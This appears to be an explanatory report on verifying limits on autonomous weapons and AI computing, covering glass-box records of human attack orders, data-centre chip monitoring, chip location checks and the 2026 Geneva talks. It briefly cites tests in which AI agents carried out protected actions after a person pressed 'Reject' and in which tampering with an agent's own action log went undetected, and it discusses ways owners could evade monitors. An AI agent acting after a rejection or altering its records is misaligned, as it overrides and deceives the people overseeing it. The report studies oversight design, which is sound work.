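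An owner at war could also take the monitors off. Soldiers might have good reason to do this even if they meant to obey the treaty, because a monitor adds weight, might leak secrets and could raise an alarm when the army had no time to deal with it. A treaty could require the owner to announce a removal, but a monitor might also stop transmitting because of jamming, a flat battery or a crash. In peacetime, a thousand monitors stopping at once would be a clear warning, perhaps early enough to meet Paul Nitze's standard of detecting a violation in time to respond. In a war, the same loss of signal would be much harder to interpret, since an army that kept its drones under human control might have removed the monitors too.

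## Recording human control instead of inspecting for autonomy

A treaty could require a check after an attack that a person had ordered it, without any inspection of the weapon's software. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed this in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who want a ban on autonomous weapons. Altmann set out an updated version in 2024.

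They had concluded that inspectors could not realistically prove that a drone's software had no autonomous mode. Altmann and Sauer, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine such a mode as little more than a checkbox on a screen. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, adds that an owner could obscure or encrypt the code.

Gubrud and Altmann would therefore verify instead that a responsible person selects each target and orders each attack. An attack happens at a particular time, so it can leave records, whereas an unused autonomous mode leaves none. The treaty would still forbid states to develop or stockpile autonomous weapons, but the records could not be used to enforce that ban.

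### A recorder at each end

A recorder at the operator's console would save the video and other data the operator saw and the commands the operator gave. A camera would film the operator's hands on the controls. The record would also include identity codes for the operator and the commander who authorised the attack, who could be the same person. Gubrud and Altmann suggest storing the codes in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work. Someone could lend or steal a key. They admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and they aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

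The owner would keep these records in what Altmann calls black boxes. The treaty would add a "glass box", a tamper-proof device whose hardware and software are open for anyone to study. When the operator orders an attack, the glass box stores the time and a hash of the record, which begins just before the operator selected the target. Gubrud and Altmann call the combined hash and time stamp a use-of-force identifier.

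The weapon also carries a glass box, which stores the time when the weapon fires a gun or launches a missile and a hash of the weapon's data from the attack. Immediately afterwards, the console's glass box sends its identifier over the radio link, and the weapon's glass box stores it. The stored identifier shows that the weapon was in contact with that console at the time.

Inspectors from the treaty body would visit periodically, download the contents of the glass boxes and keep them in a database. In Altmann's version, the owner could also gather the codes on a national server for the treaty body to download remotely. The treaty body would see footage only if it asked about a particular attack, perhaps months later, when the footage no longer mattered to the fighting. It would then compute the footage's hash and compare it with the one it already held.

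Gubrud and Altmann write that a stolen database would reveal only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be gibberish, but the time stamps would show how often an army attacked and at what hours. The glass box could put the time inside the hashed record instead, but inspectors would then have to request the record to compare times.

### One attack, second by second

Suppose the operator of the small bomb-dropping drone attacks a truck. The times below are invented.

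| Time | Event | Where it is recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07.0 | The operator marks the truck | Console |
| 14:03:11.0 | The operator orders the release | Console, with the time and hash in its glass box |
| 14:03:11.6 | The clamp opens | Drone's glass box, with a hash of the drone's data |
| 14:03:12.4 | The console's identifier arrives | Drone's glass box |

If the drone's computer had chosen the truck by itself, the drone's glass box would show that the clamp opened at 14:03:11.6 but contain no identifier. The owner might try to cover this up by having an operator order an attack a moment later, but the identifier would then carry a time such as 14:03:14.0, more than two seconds too late for the order to have caused the release. If the owner instead edited the footage months later, its hash would no longer match.

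This test needs accurate clocks, because the order and the release are only 0.6 seconds apart. An ordinary quartz clock that is off by 20 parts in a million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day. If the drone's clock ran that far behind, a release that followed the order would appear to come before it. The two boxes would have to synchronise their clocks before each flight, preferably not by satellite, since an enemy may be jamming the signal.

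Jamming could also cause false alarms. The console sends its identifier after the attack, so a drone that attacked on a human's order but lost its link at 14:03:12.0 would have no identifier either. If the link failed at that moment in 2% of 200,000 attacks a month, 4,000 lawful attacks would look suspicious. The inspectors could clear many of them by finding the order in the console's glass box. It might be better for the console to send a short signed identifier with the order, and for the release controller to reject any order without one.

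Even a perfect sequence shows only that the order came before the clamp opened. The drone's computer might have been about to open it anyway. One attack would not reveal this, but a computer that opened the clamp regardless of orders would sooner or later do so before the order came, or when the operator had decided against firing.

Tests of ordinary office software provide some evidence that a record of the human decision is not enough. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents that must ask a person before taking certain actions. Seven of 300 approved tasks remained unfinished, and four publicly available workflows carried out the protected action after the person pressed "Reject". A log of the button presses would have revealed no problem in any of these cases. Gubrud and Altmann's second glass box, on the weapon, is meant to detect this kind of failure.

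### Genuine boxes, properly fitted

The scheme replaces the search for AI with an easier hardware inspection. States would register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. Inspectors would check that each glass box worked, that the owner had installed it properly, and presumably that it matched the published design, all without having to open the main computer.

Inspectors would still have to look closely at the bomb release. Gubrud and Altmann say that the glass box could detect a shot independently, rely on a signal from the weapon, or do both. An independent sensor is much safer, because if the glass box relied on the drone's computer to report a shot, an owner could write software that dropped the bomb and reported nothing. A switch on the clamp would record the clamp opening whatever the software did. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the owner could not disconnect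 the switch or fit a second clamp.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares trustworthy records with an aircraft's flight recorder. Investigators trust the recorder because the manufacturer seals it and an independent body opens it, so the crew controls neither step. A log written by the operator's own software is more like the crew's logbook. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the footage is like the logbook. The glass box is like the flight recorder, but only if the owner cannot secretly build or alter it.

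Builders of warhead detectors have struggled with that condition for decades. It is easier for a glass box to meet in one respect, because the box never has to measure anything secret. It needs a clock, some memory and a circuit that computes hashes. The treaty body could supply the boxes, let owners buy some to take apart, and remove a few from weapons at random for its own laboratory to destroy. The United States and the Soviet Union handled their neutron detectors in roughly this way.

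Even a genuine box cannot detect false footage from the recorder. A hash shows that nobody has changed the footage since the attack, but the owner could have staged it during recording. Staging would at least be harder than editing, because the false video would have to be ready within seconds and match the drone's own data, which is hashed separately.

### Attacks that leave no record

The easiest way to cheat is to use a drone that the treaty body doesn't know about. It would have no glass box, and its attacks would leave no gap in anyone's records. Altmann and Sauer suggest that a blockchain might improve the scheme. Each entry in a blockchain contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can remove an old entry undetected once others hold a copy. This would help detect deleted records but not unregistered drones.

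*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains the difference with a simple proof. If an owner leaves a forbidden action out of its log from the start, the entries and their signatures are the same as if the action had never happened, so they cannot be used to prove that it didn't. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with an AI agent's record of its own actions, leaving out some events and inventing others. A hash chain on that record flagged none of the 28 changes, while a log kept outside the software flagged all of them.

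Evidence from outside the owner's system would have to serve the same purpose here. Altmann proposes observing military exercises, inspecting bases, collecting witness accounts and searching the internet. Like Kallenborn, he would treat it as a warning sign if a weapon reacted very fast or a swarm split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. Wreckage would also become more useful under this treaty, because a drone without a registered glass box would be evidence of a violation even if investigators could not read any of its files.

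Registration would also make secret preparation harder. If a registered drone dropped a bomb by itself in a test, its records would show a release with no matching order, so a state would have to test on unregistered drones. Powerful autonomous weapons need large test programmes, which Gubrud and Altmann expect to be difficult to conceal. This argument is more convincing for a new combat aircraft than for a cheap drone with a hobby computer. Gubrud and Altmann say their measures would be enough for weapons aimed at people and non-strategic military targets, but that states might need stronger ones where the strategic balance is at stake.

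War would also destroy many records that had been kept honestly. If the enemy shot down the drone after its attack, the console's glass box would still hold the order, but nobody could compare it with the time of the release. If a shell hit the console, the drone might return with an identifier for footage that no longer existed. Promptly sending the hash codes to Altmann's national server would preserve them, and armies could back up the footage. A state could still hide records by claiming that the enemy had destroyed them, so a treaty would need a limit on how many losses to accept without an investigation.

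Drones that explode on their targets destroy their own glass boxes. For these, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data immediately before the attack to the control station, whose glass box would compute and store both hashes. This preserves some of the evidence but gives up the independent record on the weapon, because all the data now passes through the owner's control station. It also misses whatever happens after the last transmission. If the operator marks a truck and jamming then cuts the link, the record cannot show whether the drone hit that truck or switched to another. Altmann says rules for such weapons still need to be worked out. This is a serious gap, since the Lancet, V2U and Molniya all attack this way.

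Altmann considers the extra cost negligible next to that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons. This is surely right for a large reusable aircraft, but a sealed recorder with a reliable clock could be a noticeable part of the price of a foam and plywood drone that flies once. Inspectors would also have to check thousands of these drones before launch, because none would come back.

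### Did the operator decide anything?

An operator who approves whatever a computer proposes would still leave flawless records. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this with rules about how the decision is made. Their rules would require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The operator might have to take one unmistakable action to select a target and another to start the attack. Gubrud and Altmann would also consider banning control through a brain-computer interface, where it could be unclear what counts as a decision.

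The records could help enforce these rules. If one operator's key produced an order every three seconds for an hour, inspectors could see that from the time stamps before asking for any footage. The footage would show whether the computer had drawn a box around the truck, and the film of the operator's hands would show how quickly they moved. Inspectors would learn much more from these records than from examining an unused console, though they still could not know what the operator was thinking.

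The ban on relying on machine assessment is so strict that many armies would already break it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Tomahawk missile destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. The likely cause was that Maven, an AI system the Pentagon uses to process intelligence, had worked from old data that still listed the school as a military site. A recorder at the launch console would probably have shown a person giving a proper order. The mistake was in information that person received from elsewhere, so a useful record would have to include where the target came from as well as who approved it.

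### Handing over the footage

A hash prevents a state from substituting false footage, but it cannot make the state hand over the real footage. Gubrud and Altmann argue that states would want to prove their innocence when falsely accused. Both would let a state reveal only selected details of an attack. Altmann would wait months before asking for them, though probably not much more than a year. Gubrud suggests that the treaty body might also have a quota of routine random checks, so that a request would not always amount to an accusation.

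Releasing only part of a record requires a small change to the hashing. A single hash of the whole record can confirm only the whole record, so a state that blacked out part of the video would fail the check. The glass box could instead hash the video, the commands and the film of the operator's hands separately, and then hash the list of those hashes. The state could then hand over the commands and the film, but only the hash of the video. Inspectors could confirm that all three belonged to the original record without seeing the video.

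Many states might still refuse to hand over footage, and a refusal would be hard to interpret. Footage of a lawful human order can also show a camera's quality, a unit's tactics or the deaths of civilians. A state that had obeyed the rule about autonomy might still withhold footage to avoid a war crimes case. The treaty could count repeated refusals as violations, but states would have to accept that rule before they joined, and their record on oversight is not encouraging. Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the 128 arms control agreements they examined have no oversight. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that detailed regulation of AI devices in weapons will face severe political challenges, and requiring a foreign-approved recorder on every drone would surely raise some of them.

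### What armies already record

Altmann's strongest practical argument is that armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks. Military Times (2026) reports that Ukraine's forces have since done this on a large scale, recording 819,737 drone hits confirmed by video in 2025. Units earn points for hits and exchange them for equipment, and thousands of videos arrive every day, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

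*The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, shows that monthly confirmed hits logged in the army's digital command system rose from 105,798 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June. An identifier with a 32-byte hash and an 8-byte time stamp takes up 40 bytes, so the identifiers for all of June's hits would fit in about 8 megabytes, roughly the size of one large photograph.

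Nor would the treaty body have to watch 200,000 videos. Suppose a person had not ordered 1,000 of the attacks, and that the footage would reveal this. If inspectors requested 600 records at random, their chance of including at least one of the 1,000 would be

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1{,}000}{200{,}218}\right)^{600}\approx 0.95.$$

At half an hour each, the 600 records would take 300 hours to review, or about two people's work for a month.

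But Ukraine's system is built to count successes, so units have little reason to submit misses or strikes on the wrong target. About 95% of drone units had joined by 2026, according to the defence minister in *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered*, so some had not. A video of an exploding truck also does not show who ordered the attack. Ukraine has therefore shown that an army can collect and check footage during a war, but not that an inspector could use the footage to verify human control.

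### What still has to be built

The full scheme remains a design. *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), by the international expert panel iPRAW, surveyed the challenges and possible solutions but deliberately did not propose a verification regime. Five years later, Altmann was still calling for engineers to develop glass boxes and test them in simulations, and for a systematic study of how states might cheat. He also wanted work on defensive guns such as the American Phalanx, which shoots down incoming missiles too quickly for a person to approve each shot. The treaty would exempt such weapons if a person supervised them, so their records would have to show supervision instead of an order. For hardware tests, Altmann points to the joint exercises in which Britain, Norway and others have practised verifying nuclear disarmament.

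*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes to register each autonomous system and turn its mission plan into limits that an onboard device enforces, even without a radio link. The paper's worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone, and it leaves lethal weapons for a later paper. Like Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the design includes a registry, but it would apply the commander's judgement through rules written beforehand, "at the speed of the system". Gubrud and Altmann would not accept that as human control, because they want a person to select each target.

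States could test the recording scheme before agreeing on any treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic. An army that already films its attacks would need to add only the hashing software, the glass boxes and a way to read them.

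## Monitoring AI chips in data centres

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns data centres rather than weapons. Companies train and run their largest models there, on thousands of expensive chips. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that research starts there because AI needs data, algorithms and chips, and chips are the easiest of the three to control because they are physical objects.

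The Oxford researchers rated how well states could verify different agreements, both today and after five years of serious effort. The rating for rules on computing in data centres rose from "no" to "yes", while the rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rose only from "very limited" to "limited". But some weapons depend on data centres, because armies need them to train large models and a drone can be controlled by AI running in a data centre a thousand kilometres away.

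### Six ways to check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the work an owner declares follows the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The paper describes six largely independent "layers" of evidence, so that a cheat who defeated one would still have to get past the others.

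| Layer | What inspectors would get | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | Protected records of what the chip ran | Some versions are already common | Inspectors may distrust the chip's supplier |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Engineers still have to design taps or find suitable ones | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
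| Sensors, such as power meters | An estimate of how much work the chips did | Engineers still have to design sensors or find suitable ones | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Ready to use | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Has precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Has precedents | Other states can't easily check it |

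The chip's own features work much like attestation on a weapon. The taps and sensors are separate devices, which both sides could examine before installation.

A tap sits on the cables between chips. Thousands of chips working on one model constantly exchange results, so the traffic depends on what they are doing. If an owner declared that a group of chips spent March running an approved language model, the tap could store hashes of the traffic while the owner kept the data. Inspectors would then pick a few minutes at random, have a computer that both sides trusted repeat the declared work for those minutes, and compare the hashes. However, chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, which changes the hash even when the owner is honest. Baker and colleagues therefore examine ways to make the repeated work produce exactly the same results.

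Power meters help inspectors find work that the owner did not declare. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and the owner's declared jobs would occupy 6,000 of them. If the meters show enough power use for 9,000, inspectors would want to know what the other 3,000 were doing.

None of this equipment would reveal a data centre that inspectors didn't know about. They could find one by comparing an owner's chip inventory with sales records, visiting sites and counting the chips in the racks. Baker and colleagues suggest using satellite images as well. They limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for several months, which exempts smaller users. The Oxford researchers assume, pessimistically, that developers will soon be able to train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. In that case, inspectors would have to visit small data centres too.

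### How far along the tools are

Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. The five-year estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* also depends on serious work. One scheme in that paper requires special monitoring hardware inside data centres and a separate data centre, inspected by both sides, that can analyse confidential material without revealing it to anyone. The separate data centre would serve as an information barrier, and both sides would have to trust its chips.

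Engineers have begun small trials. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is testing verification methods on servers with H100 chips, an earlier Nvidia model. A government-funded red team controls Lucid's test plan and publishes both failures and successes. This matters because both companies build verification tools and have an interest in optimistic reports. Results from a rack also may not hold in a data centre with thousands of chips and an owner who wants to cheat.

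Political support for this work grew on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gives the full text and reports 1,224 signatures. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop them. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it.

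The letter mentions neither verification nor weapons, but Amodo treats it as a request for verification technology. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* explains the connection: companies and countries could slow down together only if they could check that the others were doing the same. That is a fair reading, but the tools it implies would measure large training runs, so they would help arms inspectors only where a weapon depended on such a run.

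### Large models that direct weapons

Some military systems depend on large models. Fujimoto and Benz describe command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes attacks. Defence contractors have also partnered with prominent AI companies, so Fujimoto and Benz expect the most advanced general-purpose models to become part of military tools.

Monitors in a data centre might show which of these models an army was running. Amodo wants owners to be able to prove, among other things, that their chips are running a particular model that has passed agreed tests. A treaty could use such proof to keep untested models out of command centres. It could also forbid armies from training large models to choose targets, and inspectors could then examine the training data and code through the jointly trusted computers. Baker and colleagues include military limits among the rules their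 methods might help verify.

Inspectors who identify a model still do not know what people use it for. An officer could ask the same language model to summarise a weather forecast and to list targets. To find out, inspectors would also need the questions and answers, which would reveal an army's plans. A trusted computer could search them and report only whether it had found a forbidden request. The treaty would then have to define such a request precisely enough for a computer to recognise it, even if the officer never used the word "target".

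Remote targeting does not always need a data centre either. If 1,000 drones each sent 30 frames a second to a ground station, the station would have to examine 30,000 frames a second. A Jetson Orin Nano Super can run the smallest YOLO26 detector on 263 frames a second, so about 115 of these modules would be enough. They would cost roughly $46,000 and fit in a van. Monitoring that only covers installations with thousands of high-end chips would miss them.

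### Small models and cheap modules

Training the detector would be just as easy to miss. Suppose an army has 100,000 labelled pictures and goes through them 300 times. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about three times as much computing as running the model once on the same picture. With a detector that needs 5.5 billion operations per picture, the total is

$$3 \times 5.5\ \text{billion} \times 100{,}000 \times 300 \approx 5 \times 10^{17}\ \text{operations.}$$

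One graphics card that managed 10 trillion useful operations a second would finish training the detector in about 14 hours. Running 2,000 chips for two months takes 2.9 million chip-hours, about 200,000 times as much. A threshold low enough to cover the detector would also cover university laboratories and people who play video games. Ukrainian developers already equip drones with small models like this one.

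The chips themselves also pose very different inspection problems:

| | Large data centre | AI-guided drone |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Thousands of chips in one place | Often one module per drone, across thousands of drones |
| Price | Tens of thousands of dollars per chip | $399 for a Jetson Orin Nano Super |
| Visibility | A building that draws megawatts of power | A module inside a closed casing that draws up to 25 watts |
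| Mobility | Fixed in racks and wired together | Moves with the drone and may have no network connection |

The price of a chip affects whether states would pay to monitor it. A $1,000 monitoring device adds about 3% to the cost of a $30,000 data-centre chip, but it costs two and a half times as much as the Jetson. A data-centre chip is also of little use for training a large model unless it is connected to many others, and inspectors could tap those connections. The Jetson in a drone can do its whole job without being connected to other chips.

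The size of data-centre hardware also helps inspectors. Someone who removed 3,000 chips from a data centre would leave rows of empty racks, and would need another building with enough power and cooling to use them. By contrast, 3,000 Jetson modules kept off an inventory could be stored in a cupboard until the drones were ready.

### Monitoring only military computers

States could confine monitoring to the computers that run military AI. This would spare most commercial data centres and reduce the number of sites to inspect. It might also appeal to companies that don't want foreign inspectors near their customers' data.

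It is hard to decide which computers those are. Fujimoto and Benz cite Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison's observation that private companies drive AI development, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. A cloud company can rent the same chips to a hospital one day and an air force the next, and the air force may use a model that the company trained for general use.

An army could get around a treaty that covered only the computers it owned by renting others. If the treaty covered all military work wherever it ran, inspectors would also have to look at civilian work, such as a hospital's, at least closely enough to establish that it wasn't military. States could require armies to use separate, registered data centres. Inspectors could monitor those, but they would still need some evidence that no military work was running elsewhere, and whistleblowers might be the best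 source of it.

Limiting inspections this way also focuses them on the computers that states most want to keep secret. The Oxford researchers assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for sensitive work and that a treaty might have to cover it, so they had already accounted for military secrecy when they gave data centres a more hopeful rating. That rating depends on whether the confidential analysis works, which nobody has yet shown in an operating military data centre.

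### Checking where a chip is

Governments may start tracking chips for reasons other than arms control. The US Chip Security Act, for example, aims to stop people from smuggling advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The committee's chairman said he wanted confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

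On 8 December 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The next day, the Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the House's final version included the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the package within days. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, also expected a House vote as early as that week.

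The version of the Chip Security Act that the committee passed in March gave the Commerce Department a year to require some mechanism on exported chips that could reveal illegal diversion, as quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The options are inspections of the buyer's site, statements from companies, and location signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

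Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which would let an owner prepare for them, and argues that they should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sensible, but advance warning helps a smuggler less than it helps someone hiding a forbidden object. The smuggler would have to bring the missing chips back from China or borrow others, which would work only if inspectors didn't check the serial numbers.

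Timing a chip's reply to a message can show how far away the chip could be, because no signal travels faster than light. Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Singapore. A trusted computer there sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. If the answer arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A smuggler could delay the answer, which would make the chip seem farther away, but could not speed it up. To cheat, the smuggler would have to extract the key and put it in another device in Singapore.

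A slow answer narrows down the chip's location much less. If a busy network delayed the answer to 30 milliseconds, the possible distance would grow to 4,500 kilometres, a range that includes much of China, even though the chip had never moved. An answer also shows only where the chip was at that moment, so the check has to run repeatedly.

Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do this, according to Newsroom America. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, but it already offers a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. The tool could indicate which country a chip is in.

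The Act would probably not cover the modules in Russian drones. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defines the covered chips by their export-control class. Under the US rules of October 2023, a chip was in the main class only if its performance score was at least 1,600. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The Jetson Orin Nano Super performs 33 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 264. A later draft published by the House Rules Committee would have let the commerce secretary narrow the list to products marketed for AI data centres.

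Congress could lower the limit, but location checks would still work poorly for Jetsons. A data-centre chip is online nearly all the time, so a missing response is suspicious. Many Jetsons run offline in factory machines and student robots, so a missing response wouldn't show that one was in a crated drone. Once the drone was in service, its owner would be unlikely to let the module respond to signals, since that could reveal the drone's position. Even if a module did report that it was in Russia, it might be in a warehouse robot rather than a drone.

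A register of buyers might be more useful for weapons. Rehman points out that the March version allowed the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip, and suggests that such records could later help verify a treaty. If the register also covered Jetson modules, investigators who found one in a wreck could look up its serial number. They could trace it past the first buyer only if every reseller, including people selling used modules online, had reported the next sale.

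## The Geneva talks and the political obstacles

States have to agree on a rule before inspectors can check a drone for compliance. They negotiate mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. The parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support.

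### The 2026 mandate

A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said it adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. He presented the report the following week at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The parties then had to decide at their November review conference what to do with it.

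Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day in a dispute over the rights of observers, as Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported. The talks ended in the early hours of 21 November. According to Jurist, a legal news service, states told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

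The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. In September, Russia's delegate had told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm in war.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. During the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published its count of their supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties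 to the Convention.

Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts have moved from formulating elements of an instrument to drafting the instrument itself, but the Convention can produce at most a non-binding text if the United States and Russia still object in 2028.

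The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. At the September meeting, Singapore warned that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states that have significant capabilities in these weapons. This applies especially to inspections, because members could open one another's drones but not those of a state that stayed out, such as Russia.

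### What the states said about checking

In den Bosch summarised the experts' report for the September meeting. He said it describes what an autonomous weapon is, affirms that the laws of war apply, requires "control and human judgment", and lists measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable. His summary did not mention inspection. In the UN transcript, France's delegate lists "verification measures" among the report's contents, but software produced the transcript, partly from an interpreter's voice, so the delegate may have said something else. None of the 26 governments that spoke in that discussion asked for inspectors to examine weapons.

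The table shows how close some of them came. Turkey's position comes from the experts' final session earlier that month.

| State | What it wanted | Closest it came to verification |
|---|---|---|
| United States | More expert work | Voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law |
| Russia | More discussion, no new restrictions | Each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| China | A new mandate acceptable to everyone | Nothing |
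| India | More time, and no obstacles to research | States could discuss how they apply the agreed principles at home |
| Israel | More discussion within the Convention | Nothing |
| Turkey | No binding instrument | No duty to share technology, source code or training data |
| Brazil | A binding protocol | Traceability in the use of the weapons |

Exchanges like those the United States and India suggested could show other governments what rules an army says it follows, but would not let anyone check whether it follows them.

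Turkey came closest to discussing what an inspector might see, and it wanted to rule out such access. At the final session, its delegate insisted that nobody should read the report as "requiring the sharing of proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to a United Nations transcript. Mittelsteadt had proposed looking for chips partly because owners would refuse to show their code, but "proprietary technologies" could also cover a custom chip.

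The absence of inspections is normal for this Convention, which has no inspectorate. But the experts also deleted passages that a later verification system could have built on. Brazil, Ireland, Norway and Cuba regretted the loss of language on traceability, which could have supported a duty to keep records like those in Gubrud and Altmann's glass-box scheme. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that some delegations had already complained in January that agreed language on traceability was missing. Ireland said the chair's draft of 5 June included this language and that it was dropped in the final deliberations.

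Ireland also regretted the loss of a requirement to review a weapon's legality again after someone modifies it. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement for a person to authorise important changes to a weapon's targets. Both requirements would have applied to software updates, which are also the reason an inspector's findings go out of date so quickly. The United States said the group had simply needed more time to agree on how to review modifications, so the subject may return in 2027.

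### A definition based on capability

The December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. At the final session, in den Bosch stated for the record that the group understood the definition in the finished version to depend on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. The ICRC (2026) had written in an August working paper that states must not weaken the definition or narrow its scope.

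This definition is demanding for inspectors. A drone whose autonomous mode has never been switched on can still attack by itself, so a record showing that humans controlled every attack would not show that the drone falls outside the definition.

The definition is less clear for a drone that carries a powerful AI chip but no targeting software. If the drone counts as capable because its owner could load the software in minutes, searching for chips would be a good test, but many drones that use AI only to navigate would count as autonomous weapons. If it doesn't count until the software is installed, inspectors would still have to examine files. States that adopt the definition will have to choose between these readings, and how useful hardware inspection can be will depend on which they choose.

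In den Bosch also explained how precisely a person must choose the target. A weapon may attack a particular formation that soldiers have identified, but if they give it only a category and it picks the objects itself, it is an autonomous weapon. This distinction would help classify the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. If its crew had told it to look for propane tanks, it would probably count as autonomous, even though they had chosen the petrol station. Investigators would still need the drone's files to find out what the crew had told it.

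### What an open casing gives away

None of the governments in Geneva explained why they had left out inspections, but political scientists have studied why states so often refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that any monitoring thorough enough to show compliance would often endanger the state being watched. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War, and in the disarmament of Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

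Suppose inspectors open a drone only to look for an AI chip. They can hardly avoid seeing the camera next to it. Say they recognise a model that takes pictures 640 pixels wide, with a lens that covers 60 degrees, and they estimate that the detector needs a truck to be at least 20 pixels long. For a truck 7 metres long, the drone would have to come within

$$\frac{7\ \text{m}}{\tan(20\times 60^\circ/640)}\approx 214\ \text{m}$$

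before it could recognise the truck. At 20 metres a second, the truck's crew would have about ten seconds to release smoke. The inspectors might also read the part number of the radio and learn which frequencies to jam.

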